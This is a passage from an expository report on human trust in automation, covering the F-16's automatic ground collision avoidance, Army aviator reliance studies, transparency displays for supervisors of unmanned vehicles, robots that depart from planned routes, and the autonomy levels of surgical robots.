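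A questionnaire at the end of the run could miss this delay. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, point out that researchers usually measure trust after a run, which hides changes during it and gives too much weight to the first and last events. The evacuation studies also could not show whether people would have learned to use the robot more selectively, because each person made only one choice in the staged fire and two in the online escape.

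One recent study suggests that they might. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows How Blind People Share Control With Robots* describes six blind participants who used a guide robot in a Tokyo museum over three weeks. They came across crowds, blocked paths and unexpected obstacles, and kept deciding when to follow the robot and when to act on their own. A study of six people in a museum cannot show how anyone would behave in a fire, but these participants had weeks to get to know their robot, compared with only minutes for those at Georgia Tech.

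## Automatic ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that takes control of a fighter aircraft about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014. The Patriot crews and the people in the staged fire relied on a machine too readily, but with Auto GCAS undertrust is more dangerous, because pilots can switch the system off and lose its protection.

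The system is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground or sea. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Some of these pilots are disoriented and may feel level while diving upside down. Others pass out because hard manoeuvres drain blood from the brain.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that engineers designed Auto GCAS to prevent up to 98% of the crashes in the historical record. At that rate, of 100 dives that would otherwise kill the pilot, two would end in a crash if pilots always left the system on, and about 12 would if they switched it off for one flight in ten.

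Overtrust can also kill, because a pilot who expects a rescue may fly more recklessly. But reckless flying would have to cause six times as many dives that need a rescue to do as much harm as switching the system off for one flight in ten, and 50 times as many to cancel the system's benefit. This assumes the system still prevents 98% of crashes when pilots take risks on purpose. If it prevented only 80%, five times as many dives would cancel the benefit.

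### From predicted path to pull-up

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes the system, which the company developed with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, drawing on nearly three decades of research. The software runs in the background and predicts collisions from navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map stored on board. If a collision is imminent, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times normal gravity). The pilot doesn't need to do anything but can override the manoeuvre.

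Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Lyons and colleagues explain that this was not enough because false alarms reduce trust, a disoriented or unconscious pilot may not respond, and a pilot who does respond may make the wrong manoeuvre. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), a pilot who passes out is unconscious for 12 seconds on average and takes another 15 to recover. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive would lose almost 3,400 metres of altitude in those 27 seconds.

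### Keeping needless activations rare

Fighter pilots often fly low or dive towards the ground on purpose. A system that took over whenever the ground was close would interrupt their missions, and they would have good reason to turn it off. The developers therefore gave Auto GCAS three rules, in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions is the system's main purpose, but it ranks last because the system can only prevent crashes if pilots leave it on.

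To find out when an activation would annoy pilots, the developers had them fly towards terrain in different conditions and pull up when they reached their comfort limit. The pilots rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. From these tests the developers worked out a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when pilots stop regarding a recovery as needless and the last moment when the aircraft's sharpest recovery would clear the ground.

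Previous designs had measured nuisance by height above the ground. A simplified example shows why time works better. An aircraft flies at speed *v* towards flat ground at dive angle θ. It takes one second to roll level, then pulls up at 5 g. Gravity cancels about 1 g of the pull, so the aircraft follows a curve of radius *r* = *v*²/4*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The height it needs is:

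*h* = *v* sin θ × 1 second + *r*(1 − cos θ)

At 250 metres per second, the radius is about 1,590 metres. The last column assumes pilots tolerate a recovery that starts up to two seconds before the last possible moment.

| Dive angle | Height lost each second | Lowest height for starting the recovery | Greatest height that pilots tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 43 m | 68 m | 154 m |
| 30° | 125 m | 338 m | 588 m |

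No single trigger height suits both dives. A trigger at 338 metres would barely save the aircraft in the steep dive but would interrupt the shallow one more than six seconds earlier than necessary. A trigger at 154 metres would be acceptable in the shallow dive but too low to prevent a crash in the steep one.

Lyons and colleagues found that a single equation could approximate the timing that pilots accept in all aircraft. Differences between aircraft affect only the recovery manoeuvre. Pilots also wanted the manoeuvre to be aggressive, using much of the aircraft's capability. A gentle recovery would have to start sooner, when the pilot might still see no need for it.

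Waiting to intervene leaves little room for error. The EurAsian Times describes how the pilot of an F-22, a newer fighter with its own version of the software, lost sight of another aircraft and dived towards the ocean. The system took over at 4,520 feet, when the F-22 was flying at 800 miles per hour with its nose 42 degrees down. The aircraft came within 1,730 feet of the water. At that speed and angle it was descending about 785 feet every second, so a recovery that began a little over two seconds later would probably have failed.

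### What test pilots trusted

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The interviews lasted 20 minutes to an hour, and the researchers looked for common themes in the transcripts.

The pilots' trust depended most on the system's ability to avoid false alarms. Once they stopped worrying about interference, they accepted the technology much more readily. They also trusted it because they had seen it work. Air Combat Command reports that the laboratory's tests, which ended in 2010, included 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. That record is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 560 pull-ups under the test conditions. The 98% figure is instead the share of past crashes that the system should have been able to prevent.

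The manoeuvre also helped. F-16 pilots already learn to recover by levelling the wings and pulling up hard, so they would immediately recognise what Auto GCAS was doing, whereas a person watching R5, the Bath search robot, had to work out why it was flashing its lights.

The head-up display also shows pilots two arrow-shaped marks, called chevrons, which move towards each other as the aircraft approaches a possible collision and meet when the system is about to take over. The test pilots said these helped them anticipate what the system would do. But Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could also use the chevrons to judge how much closer to the ground they can fly. The design assumes that pilots will fly as they did before they had the system.

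These interviews are better evidence of what makes experts accept a system than of how well their trust is calibrated. The researchers don't report how many pilots mentioned each factor, and test pilots see far more activations than other pilots do. One co-author, Mark Skoog of NASA, had also spent decades developing the technology, which Service to America Medals calls his life's work.

Niedober (2014) describes a related case study of engineers and test pilots, which attributes the system's success to new technical solutions and close agreement between the two groups' cultures. The findings suggest that the system's design and testing promoted "effective trust calibration". To confirm this, researchers would also need to ask pilots when the system will fail and compare their answers with its real limits.

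### Counting the saves

Pilots in the operational fleet also get evidence from news of other pilots' rescues. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system saved two pilots within four months of its introduction. Ground collisions killed two other F-16 pilots in November and December 2014, when the Air Force had only begun to install the system. In 2020, according to Popular Science, the system saved two pilots who had passed out over Nevada about six months apart.

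The Air Force Safety Center counts 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved by the system, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). The Aviationist repeated those numbers in November 2025. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots in the 12 F-16s, so with the three F-22 pilots the total is 15 aircraft and 16 people.

Other totals differ. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division announced that Israel would install the system on its F-16s. She said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The number of F-16s is the same as in 2022, which could mean there have been no more saves or that the company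 has not updated its figure.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a save. The Safety Center includes all three F-22 incidents, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one, from 2020. The EurAsian Times attributes the difference to changes in the available data and differences between software versions. Counting saves also requires judging what the pilot would have done without help, which is easy if the pilot was unconscious but harder if the pilot was awake.

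The evidence here cannot show how much pilots' trust in the system changed after a documented save, though it would be natural for them to trust it more. According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, the wider research project led by Nhut Ho ran from 2012 to 2014, so it took place mostly before the system entered service.

*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) surveyed 142 active-duty pilots from the operational F-16 fleet. It tested a standard model of technology acceptance, in which people find a system more useful if it is easy to use, and use it more if they find it useful. Perceived usefulness was strongly related to use, and ease of use was moderately related to perceived usefulness. A save is good evidence that the system is useful, so the link between usefulness and use fits the idea that saves encourage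 pilots to keep the system on. But the survey relied on self-reports and did not compare the same pilots before and after a save.

### When reported trust does not predict use

A US Army study shows why it matters whether researchers ask people about their use of a machine or record it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 Army aviators who had flown an average of almost 2,200 hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any task to automation whenever they liked, and they saw an on-screen suggestion to do so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

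After each trial, the aviators filled in the twelve-statement trust questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. The computer recorded how long they left the automation on. Neither their trust scores nor their answers to a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust technology predicted how much they used it. Aviators with a higher general tendency to trust technology did, however, report more trust after the trials.

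The aviators' choices depended more on the task. The researchers recorded whether each aviator chose, unprompted, to hand over each task in each trial, which gave 68 cases per task.

| Task | Cases in which the aviator handed it over |
|---|---|
| Managing resources | 59 (87%) |
| Tracking a target | 51 (75%) |
| Communications | 25 (37%) |
| Monitoring systems | 24 (35%) |

Aviators were more likely to follow an on-screen prompt if they felt busy. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they didn't. They also left the automation on longer if they had started it themselves.

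The aviators' scores rose by about one point for every extra 10% of the time that the automation was on, although they did not feel less busy. But they used it about equally at 70% and 90% reliability. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels seemed "good enough" to someone with four tasks to manage. Using it equally could be sensible if the aviators would have done worse than 70% by hand. They may also not have noticed the difference in reliability in five minutes.

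The study does not prove that trust has no effect on use. With 17 people, it could have missed a moderate relationship between their general tendency to trust and their use of the automation, because a simple correlation would need to exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The participants' lives were also not at risk. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of using a questionnaire to predict whether pilots will keep Auto GCAS switched on. The Air Force could learn more from records of when pilots turn it off or override it.

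The aviators in the experiment also had to choose to start the automation, while Auto GCAS, when on, protects an F-16 pilot without any action. A pilot with little trust in it might therefore still rely on it for years, unless a needless activation gave them a reason to turn it off.

### How strongly performance affects trust

The test pilots' emphasis on performance agrees with the wider research on robots. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) combined earlier studies that measured people's trust in robots they had seen or worked with. Ten papers reported correlations, and 11 studies compared groups in experiments.

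| What might influence trust | Average correlation with trust | Average difference between groups, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance, such as reliability and false alarms | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Robot's other attributes, such as appearance and personality | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Environment, such as the task and team | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| The person, such as experience and personality | 0.09 | −0.02 |

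Performance had the strongest relationship with trust in both sets of results. But with a correlation of 0.34, it accounted for only about 12% of the variation in trust, so two people could see the same performance and trust the robot to very different degrees. The experimental result for performance comes from only two studies, though they agreed closely. The near-zero result for personal factors also comes from two studies, but those disagreed sharply, so it is weak evidence that such factors don't matter.

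The meta-analysis measures what raises or lowers trust, not whether trust is calibrated. Performance also can't build trust in a robot that nobody uses. Hancock and colleagues give the example of SWORD, an armed robot that the US military deployed to Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but troops never used it in the field because they did not trust it to work properly in dangerous situations. Auto GCAS avoided this problem partly because pilots could gain experience of it on ordinary flights, without first having to trust it with their lives.

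### What experience teaches and what it leaves out

The chevrons show pilots when Auto GCAS is about to act, but pilots learn whether it will interfere with real missions only by flying many of them. Each low pass or steep dive without an interruption is evidence that the nuisance rule works, and a pilot might make hundreds of these observations in a year.

Pilots get far less evidence about rescues from their own experience. Air Combat Command says that more than 600 F-16s had the system by 2016. If 600 aircraft had carried it for eight years, 12 saves would be one per 400 aircraft-years, so nearly all pilots will finish their careers without needing it. They learn about rescues from cockpit videos and other people's accounts. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit describes a meeting between the squadron's test pilots and engineers and a trainee from an allied country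 who had passed out and was saved by the system.

Pilots can learn little from stories of saves about how often the system fails. Even if it prevented only 90% of crashes, 12 dangerous dives would still have a 28% chance of all ending in saves. To estimate its reliability, pilots would also need to know how many aircraft hit the ground with the system installed and switched on, which the published totals of saves don't include.

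A pilot can therefore have good reason to trust Auto GCAS and still be wrong about when it will not act. On a normal flight it does not intervene, so the pilot cannot tell from its inactivity whether it is able to. It protects only against hitting the ground, and avoiding other aircraft requires a separate system, Auto ACAS. Since Auto GCAS relies on stored terrain data, it presumably cannot avoid a mast or cable that the data omit. Its rules are also ranked so that preventing a collision does not always come first.

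According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, all active F-22s and nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As had the system, but only about two-thirds of its F-16s did. A pilot who moved to an older F-16 without it could still expect to be rescued. Upgrades can also make a pilot's mental model outdated. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force is still expanding the F-16 system and increasing its ability to activate.

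The stated capability may add to the confusion. Lyons and colleagues describe "up to" 98% as a design goal based on past crashes. The Air Force Research Laboratory states on its public page, without qualification, that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions. Pilots can't learn from either description which crashes make up the other 2%. They are unlikely to discover those cases safely in the air, so they would have to practise them in a simulator, including dives in which the system does nothing.

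## Displays for people who supervise military robots

An F-16 pilot flies one aircraft, and the chevrons on the display only need to show when Auto GCAS will act. But the US military also wants one person to supervise several unmanned vehicles at once. One person can't steer them all by hand, so planning software, which researchers call an agent, proposes which vehicle to send and by what route. To decide well whether to accept or reject the plan, the operator needs to know why the agent chose it and what will probably happen if the vehicles follow it.

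In some experiments, explanations helped people reject bad plans, but in another, an explanation kept people trusting a robot whose plan was about to fail.

### Three levels on one screen

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model of what such an operator's screen should show. The report, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, builds on Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness. In that theory, a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and predicts what will happen next. Chen and colleagues turn this into three levels of information about the agent:

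- Level 1 is the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is the outcome it predicts, with the likelihood of success and any uncertainty.

This invented example uses display ideas from the report to show how the levels fit on one screen. A truck has stopped outside a base at night, and the operator wants a closer look. Drone A could get there in two minutes but has only a daylight camera. Drone B has a thermal camera but needs at least four minutes, and a ground vehicle would need nine. The agent recommends Drone B.

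| Level | What the screen shows | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dashed line on the map from Drone B to the truck, which turns solid when the operator approves the plan; each vehicle's fuel, speed and current task | The agent wants to send Drone B |
| 2 | Larger icons for vehicles that can arrive sooner and fainter icons for those less suited to the task, so Drone A is large but faint; a grid of squares for Drone B's fuel, with a red line at the reserve | Drone A is faster but can't see in the dark, and Drone B has enough fuel |
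| 3 | An arrival time of four to six minutes; a wide band around the route; a red mark beside the weather report, which is three hours old | Drone B may be late, and the estimate depends on old data |

Without the second level, an operator might overrule the agent and send the nearest drone.

The model covers most of the six inspection items and adds two things they leave out, the agent's reasoning and its predictions. A displayed prediction is suitable for inspection only if somebody can check it, which an inspector could do here if the system recorded each predicted arrival time beside the actual one.

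Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, had already drawn up a similar list. His example is a rescue robot that hovers for a long time. This makes sense to an operator who knows the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but looks like a fault to one who thinks it is flying home. Lyons also wants the robot to show the information it has about the human, such as who is responsible for which task and whether the operator is overloaded.

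Chen and colleagues do not think every operator needs all three levels. Someone in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. This would matter to a crew like the one that hit the F/A-18. That crew had seconds to act, and its speed data was on a separate tab. But three years later nobody had tested the idea, according to *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence department.

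The third level is the hardest to display well, because people often misread probabilities. An improvement from 95% to 99% looks small, but the same improvement written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold increase. Chen and colleagues suggest ranges or graphics instead of single numbers. They also advise military designers to show the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, because people tend to gamble when they are trying to avoid a loss. However, a 90% chance of success sounds better than a 10% chance of failure, so following this advice could make a weak plan more attractive.

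Chen and colleagues propose judging transparency by whether operators accept an agent's good plans and reject its bad ones. They say they do not expect transparency to increase trust, because operators should trust an agent less if a display reveals that it is unreliable.

### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through a computer. For every mission, an intelligent agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as the alternative. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three screens. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent, made Plan A the wrong choice.

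The basic screen showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasoning, in text and in a graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed what the agent was unsure about, using transparent wedges and sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

The rates below come from Bhaskara. The last column combines them for five missions where Plan A was right and three where it was wrong.

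| Screen | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | All choices correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Someone who always chose Plan A would have been right 62.5% of the time, so participants with the basic screen did only slightly better.

With the explanations, people more often accepted good plans and rejected bad ones, so the explanations did not just make them readier to accept or reject whatever the agent proposed. Their ability to tell good plans from bad ones, measured by d′ from signal detection theory, rose from about 0.8 to 1.6 and then to 2.1. Uncertainty information helped mainly with the bad plans. It raised correct rejections by 14 percentage points and correct acceptances by only two, and the two-point increase was not statistically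 significant.

Participants took no longer to decide with the fuller screens, and their workload did not increase. They also reported more trust in the agent's decisions with the fullest screen than with the basic one. Their better choices are evidence of better calibration, but their increased trust is not, because the agent was no more reliable with the fuller screens. Plan A was right in five missions out of eight with every screen.

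The experiment's task was easier than real supervision because the information behind the agent's explanations was always accurate, and the agent went wrong only because it lacked something that the participant could know. For example, a participant who saw that the agent had weighed speed and coverage could notice that it had left out the commander's intent. The experiment does not show whether people would notice an error in the agent's reasoning.

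Rejecting Plan A also meant choosing Plan B, so anyone who correctly rejected Plan A got a good plan in its place. Chen and colleagues point out that a real operator can correctly reject the agent's plan and then replace it with another bad plan.

### Overload and ambiguity

A busy operator may not have time to read a fuller display. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) compared the same three kinds of screen in a later experiment, where participants defended a base with several unmanned vehicles. Participants again performed better with the fuller screens, and their trust was better calibrated. They did not report a significantly higher workload, but this time they responded more slowly.

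A fuller screen may be worth using even if it slows the operator down. If decisions arrive faster than the operator can make them, and the operator is as accurate as Mercado's participants, the fullest screen would give more correct decisions per hour than the basic one as long as it lengthened each decision by no more than about 26%. However, delaying decisions also does harm, which could be serious if one of them concerns an incoming missile.

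Some extra information made people's decisions worse. Bhaskara describes a 2016 experiment by Wright and colleagues in which participants guided a convoy and an agent recommended route changes. Participants accepted fewer bad recommendations when the agent's message included a reason, such as dense fog in the area, than when it gave only the recommendation. This benefit disappeared when the message also gave the time of the report, such as one hour earlier.

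A few extra words probably did not overload anyone. The researchers thought that the time made the message ambiguous. This is plausible, because a participant could not tell whether fog reported an hour ago was still there. Participants who saw the time accepted more of the agent's bad advice than those who saw only the reason, but they also reported more trust in it. This suggests overtrust, although the trend in the trust scores was only just significant (p = 0.046).

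Showing predictions can reduce the benefit of explaining an agent's reasoning. In a 2015 experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants chose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot. They used less fuel when the screen explained the agent's reasoning, but lost some of this saving when the screen also showed how each route would affect the fuel left for the whole mission. With either screen, they spent longer at each checkpoint than with a basic screen that showed neither the reasoning nor the predictions.

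The effect of uncertainty information differed between studies. In a 2016 study, Selkowitz and colleagues paused a simulation to ask participants what a robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. Participants best understood the robot's reasoning and what would happen next when the screen included predicted outcomes. Adding the uncertainty of those predictions did not improve their answers further. In an early version of the base-defence experiment, participants rated the screen that included uncertainty as the least usable, although the paper did not report full statistics.

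Bhaskara reviewed five studies and concluded that some transparency helps, but the fullest display is not always best. None of the five directly tested whether participants formed a more accurate mental model of the agent. The R5 experiments have the opposite gap, since they measured understanding but not reliance.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues also tested such displays with 34 professional ship navigators, who interpreted information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*). Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and performance in this setting but not mental workload.

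These results give little support to the idea that explanations always increase workload. But Bhaskara notes that researchers had yet to find out whether time pressure or extra work would cancel the benefits. An operator supervising eight vehicles during an attack might ignore a display that helped students or navigators in a quiet room.

### When the robot has made a mistake

Explanations may also do little to restore trust after an error. The Army Research Laboratory studied this with a simulated version of its Autonomous Squad Member, a small ground robot that accompanies infantry. Participants looked out for targets while watching a squad and its robot move through a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misinterpreted an event and did the wrong thing.

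Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, varied both the robot's reliability and how much it explained. Neither affected participants' workload, their situation awareness or the number of targets they found. Reliability did affect how much participants trusted the robot and their opinion of it, and seemed to matter more than how much the robot explained.

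According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), participants who had seen the robot make an error kept rating it as less reliable even if it made no more mistakes, and their ratings recovered slowly. They also remained less confident in their own judgement of its reliability. More explanation increased trust only in the robot's ability to collect and filter information.

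The robot always gave the reasons for its actions and their expected outcome, and the more transparent version added the underlying logic of its decisions. The result therefore shows only that this added detail did not make up for an error. The study did not test a robot that explained nothing, which might have lost even more trust.

A lasting loss of trust is not necessarily a mistake, either. Suppose an observer initially considers every level of reliability equally likely for a robot. After ten events, the observer should put the chance that the robot gets the next one right at 92% if it has made no errors and 83% if it has made one. After 20 more events without an error, the figures are 97% and 94%. The gap shrinks but does not close, much as in the study. To judge whether participants lost too much trust, researchers would need to compare the participants' estimates with figures like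 these.

Neither Bhaskara's review nor the Army's account of this study identifies any participants as soldiers, and the soldiers on the screen were simulated.

### A robot that leaves the planned route

A robot can also lose people's trust when it does something sensible that they did not expect. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, studied this with 82 people in the Netherlands, most of them university students. In a virtual military mission, each participant had to reach a drop zone with a four-legged robot before a helicopter arrived with supplies. The robot chose the route, while the participant stayed close to it and counted red and blue barrels that represented possible roadside bombs.

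In a training mission, the robot followed the agreed route across a bridge. In the next mission, it left that route before the river came into view. Half the participants heard nothing from the robot when it did this. The others heard it say that it had detected a faster route because the river had dried up, and they also heard short progress reports throughout both missions.

In the version where the detour succeeded, the team crossed the riverbed and arrived two minutes early. In the version where it failed, the riverbed had not fully dried out, quicksand blocked the way and the team missed the helicopter.

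Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 at four points in this mission. The unexplained detour caused a clear drop in trust, while trust in the robot that explained itself stayed steady.

| Moment in the mission | Difference in average trust |
|---|---|
| Just after the detour began | 1.2 points higher with the explanation |
| Just before the outcome | 1.0 points higher with the explanation |
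| After the outcome | 0.8 points higher with the explanation |
| After the outcome | 1.6 points higher if the mission succeeded |

The explanation did not increase workload or reduce the accuracy of the barrel counts, but it was only one spoken sentence, so this is a weak test of overload. The effect on trust probably came from what the robot said rather than from hearing it speak, because its progress reports during training had not changed trust.

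Kox and colleagues present steady trust as a benefit, which it was if the detour was a good idea. But the robot gave the same explanation in the missions that failed, where it was wrong about the river. Until the outcome appeared, participants who heard the explanation trusted the robot about equally whether they were heading for success or quicksand, so the explanation also protected trust in a bad plan.

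The failure then reduced trust by about the same amount whether or not the robot had explained itself, although the researchers had expected the explanation to soften the effect. People ended up trusting a robot that had explained itself and failed about as much as one that had succeeded without explaining itself.

Mercado's participants became better at rejecting bad plans when they saw the agent's reasoning, while people in the Kox study went on trusting a robot with a bad plan. The difference may be that Mercado's participants had intelligence reports and orders to compare with the plan. In the Kox study, nobody could see the river when the robot turned off, so they could not check its explanation. The students who learned why an identification aid made mistakes were in a similar position, and they too trusted the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted. A good explanation can therefore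 lead people to trust a bad plan, especially when they have no other evidence.

Kox and colleagues did not measure reliance, because participants had to stay with the robot whatever they thought of it. They suggest that a real robot should ask permission before it departs from a plan, or that the team should agree beforehand when it may do so. If the robot sent a picture of the riverbed with its request, the operator could check the request against it. The researchers warn that military personnel might have reacted differently to the outcome, even in a virtual mission.

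### Trust in a group of robots

An operator with several robots must also decide whether one robot's mistake is a reason to doubt the others. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, distinguish trust in an individual robot from trust in the whole system, and warn that a mission could fail if either falls too low. Trust can spread from one robot to the rest, or come from outside the group, as when a firefighter who has never seen a particular robot trusts it because of good experiences with the service that supplied it.

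Whether spillover is a mistake depends on what caused the error. Suppose an operator has six drones that identify vehicles, and each handles an equal share of the work. Five are right 95% of the time. The sixth has a damaged camera and is right 60% of the time. The operator would be right 80% of the time using the same pictures.

| What the operator does | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Relies on the five good drones and checks the sixth drone's pictures | 92.5% |
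| Relies on all six | 89.2% |
| Stops relying on all six after the faulty one makes mistakes | 80% |

An operator who distrusts the whole group loses nearly four times as many correct answers as one who trusts the faulty drone. But if the error comes from software that all six drones share, and sun glare lowers the accuracy of all six to 60%, the operator is right to stop relying on any of them. A display that showed the cause of an error and which other robots it might affect would help the operator tell these cases apart.

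Managing several vehicles with different abilities also adds to an operator's workload. Bhaskara warns that an operator under this strain may lose track of the situation or rely on the agents too much.

Webb and Hunt point out that most research on trust involves one person and one machine, and few experiments have used several real, moving robots. They propose a framework for keeping trust "good enough" during a mission. The system would estimate people's trust as they worked, for example from where they looked or how closely their movements matched the robot's. If trust fell too low for the task, the robot could try to rebuild it or hand more control to a person, so the task required less trust.

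A mission may require an operator to trust a robot more than its performance justifies. Webb and Hunt allow for this by including steps to lower trust when a robot is poorly suited to its task. The system would therefore have to monitor the robot's performance as closely as the operator's trust. If an operator loses trust in a drone because its camera is failing, an explanation that restores that trust would make the operator more likely to rely on the faulty camera.

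## Surgical robots and AI navigation in the operating room

A surgeon at a robot's console usually sees the operation only through one camera inside the patient, whereas a drone operator whose camera is failing can send another drone. With most surgical robots, the surgeon still makes every decision and controls every movement, and trusts the robot to reproduce those movements accurately and show their effect. Some newer systems also show the surgeon where an instrument is, or perform part of the operation themselves.

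### At the console

The best-known surgical robot is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. Surgeons used it for about 3.15 million operations in 2025, according to company figures that Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) cite in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. The surgeon sits at a console and sees a magnified, three-dimensional picture of the inside of the body. The robot translates the surgeon's hand, wrist and finger movements into movements of miniature instruments and may filter out a tremor, but it doesn't decide where to cut.

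With most robotic instruments, a surgeon at the console can't feel resistance when pulling on an organ, as they would with a handheld instrument, and has to judge the force from how the tissue stretches. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports that Intuitive announced European clearance in September 2026 for da Vinci 5 instruments that pass pushing and pulling forces back to the controls. A surgeon who uses both kinds will need to remember which is fitted. A lack of resistance suggests that the tip of a new instrument is touching nothing, but the older instruments transmit no resistance even when they are touching tissue.

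### Six levels of autonomy

For *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) screened 37,981 records from US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) databases and identified 49 robots that the agency had cleared, in new or expanded versions, between 2015 and 2023. They rated each robot's autonomy on a six-level scale according to its most advanced ability.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Robots |
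|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | There is no robot | Everything | Not counted |
| 1: robot assistance | Steadies, guides or limits the surgeon's movements | Controls every movement directly | 42 (86%) |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action | Selects the task and supplies the details | 4 (8%) |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Proposes plans for the patient, then carries out the approved one | Chooses or revises the plan, then supervises | 3 (6%) |
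| 4: high-level autonomy | Selects the best plan, carries it out and makes minor changes | Approves the plan and supervises | 0 |
| 5: full autonomy | Plans and performs the whole procedure without needing approval | May supervise or step in | 0 |

The da Vinci is at level 1. AquaBeam, at level 2, removes prostate tissue with a jet of water once the treatment map is complete. TSolution One, at level 3, plans a knee or hip operation from the patient's anatomy and mills the bone while the surgeon watches. Of the other two level 3 robots, one takes prostate biopsies and the other extracts hair follicles for transplants.

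A surgeon using a level 1 robot mainly needs to know whether it will follow commands, while a surgeon using a level 3 robot also has to judge whether its plan is good. The level doesn't measure reliability, and Lee and colleagues caution that risk depends on the procedure. A level 3 hair-transplant robot may well be less dangerous than a level 1 robot used near the heart.

Official language is a poor guide for surgeons to these differences. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", on the grounds that every cleared system needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. Lee and colleagues counted seven of the 49 that do not. They also compared makers' websites with the FDA's summary documents, and found that the makers of three robots advertised machine-learning features that the summaries did not mention. A surgeon who read only the website couldn't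 tell whether the FDA had assessed those features. The study did not grade how clearly each label states the robot's autonomy. Only 19 of the 49 robots had accompanying data from clinical tests, though these included all three at level 3.

Experts apply the scale differently, so printing the level on the label would not solve the problem. *Surgery 4.0* places robotic bone milling at level 4, although the surgeon first validates the plan. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* repeats the 6% figure for level 3 and describes those robots as able to suture, although none of the three level 3 robots in Lee and colleagues' review sutures. A plain sentence such as "mills the bone by itself after the surgeon approves the plan" would be harder to misread.

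### What the FDA's reports count

Researchers have studied how often surgical robots go wrong using MAUDE, the FDA's public database of suspected problems with medical devices. For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues wrote a program to find and sort the reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. The team included Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in that period.

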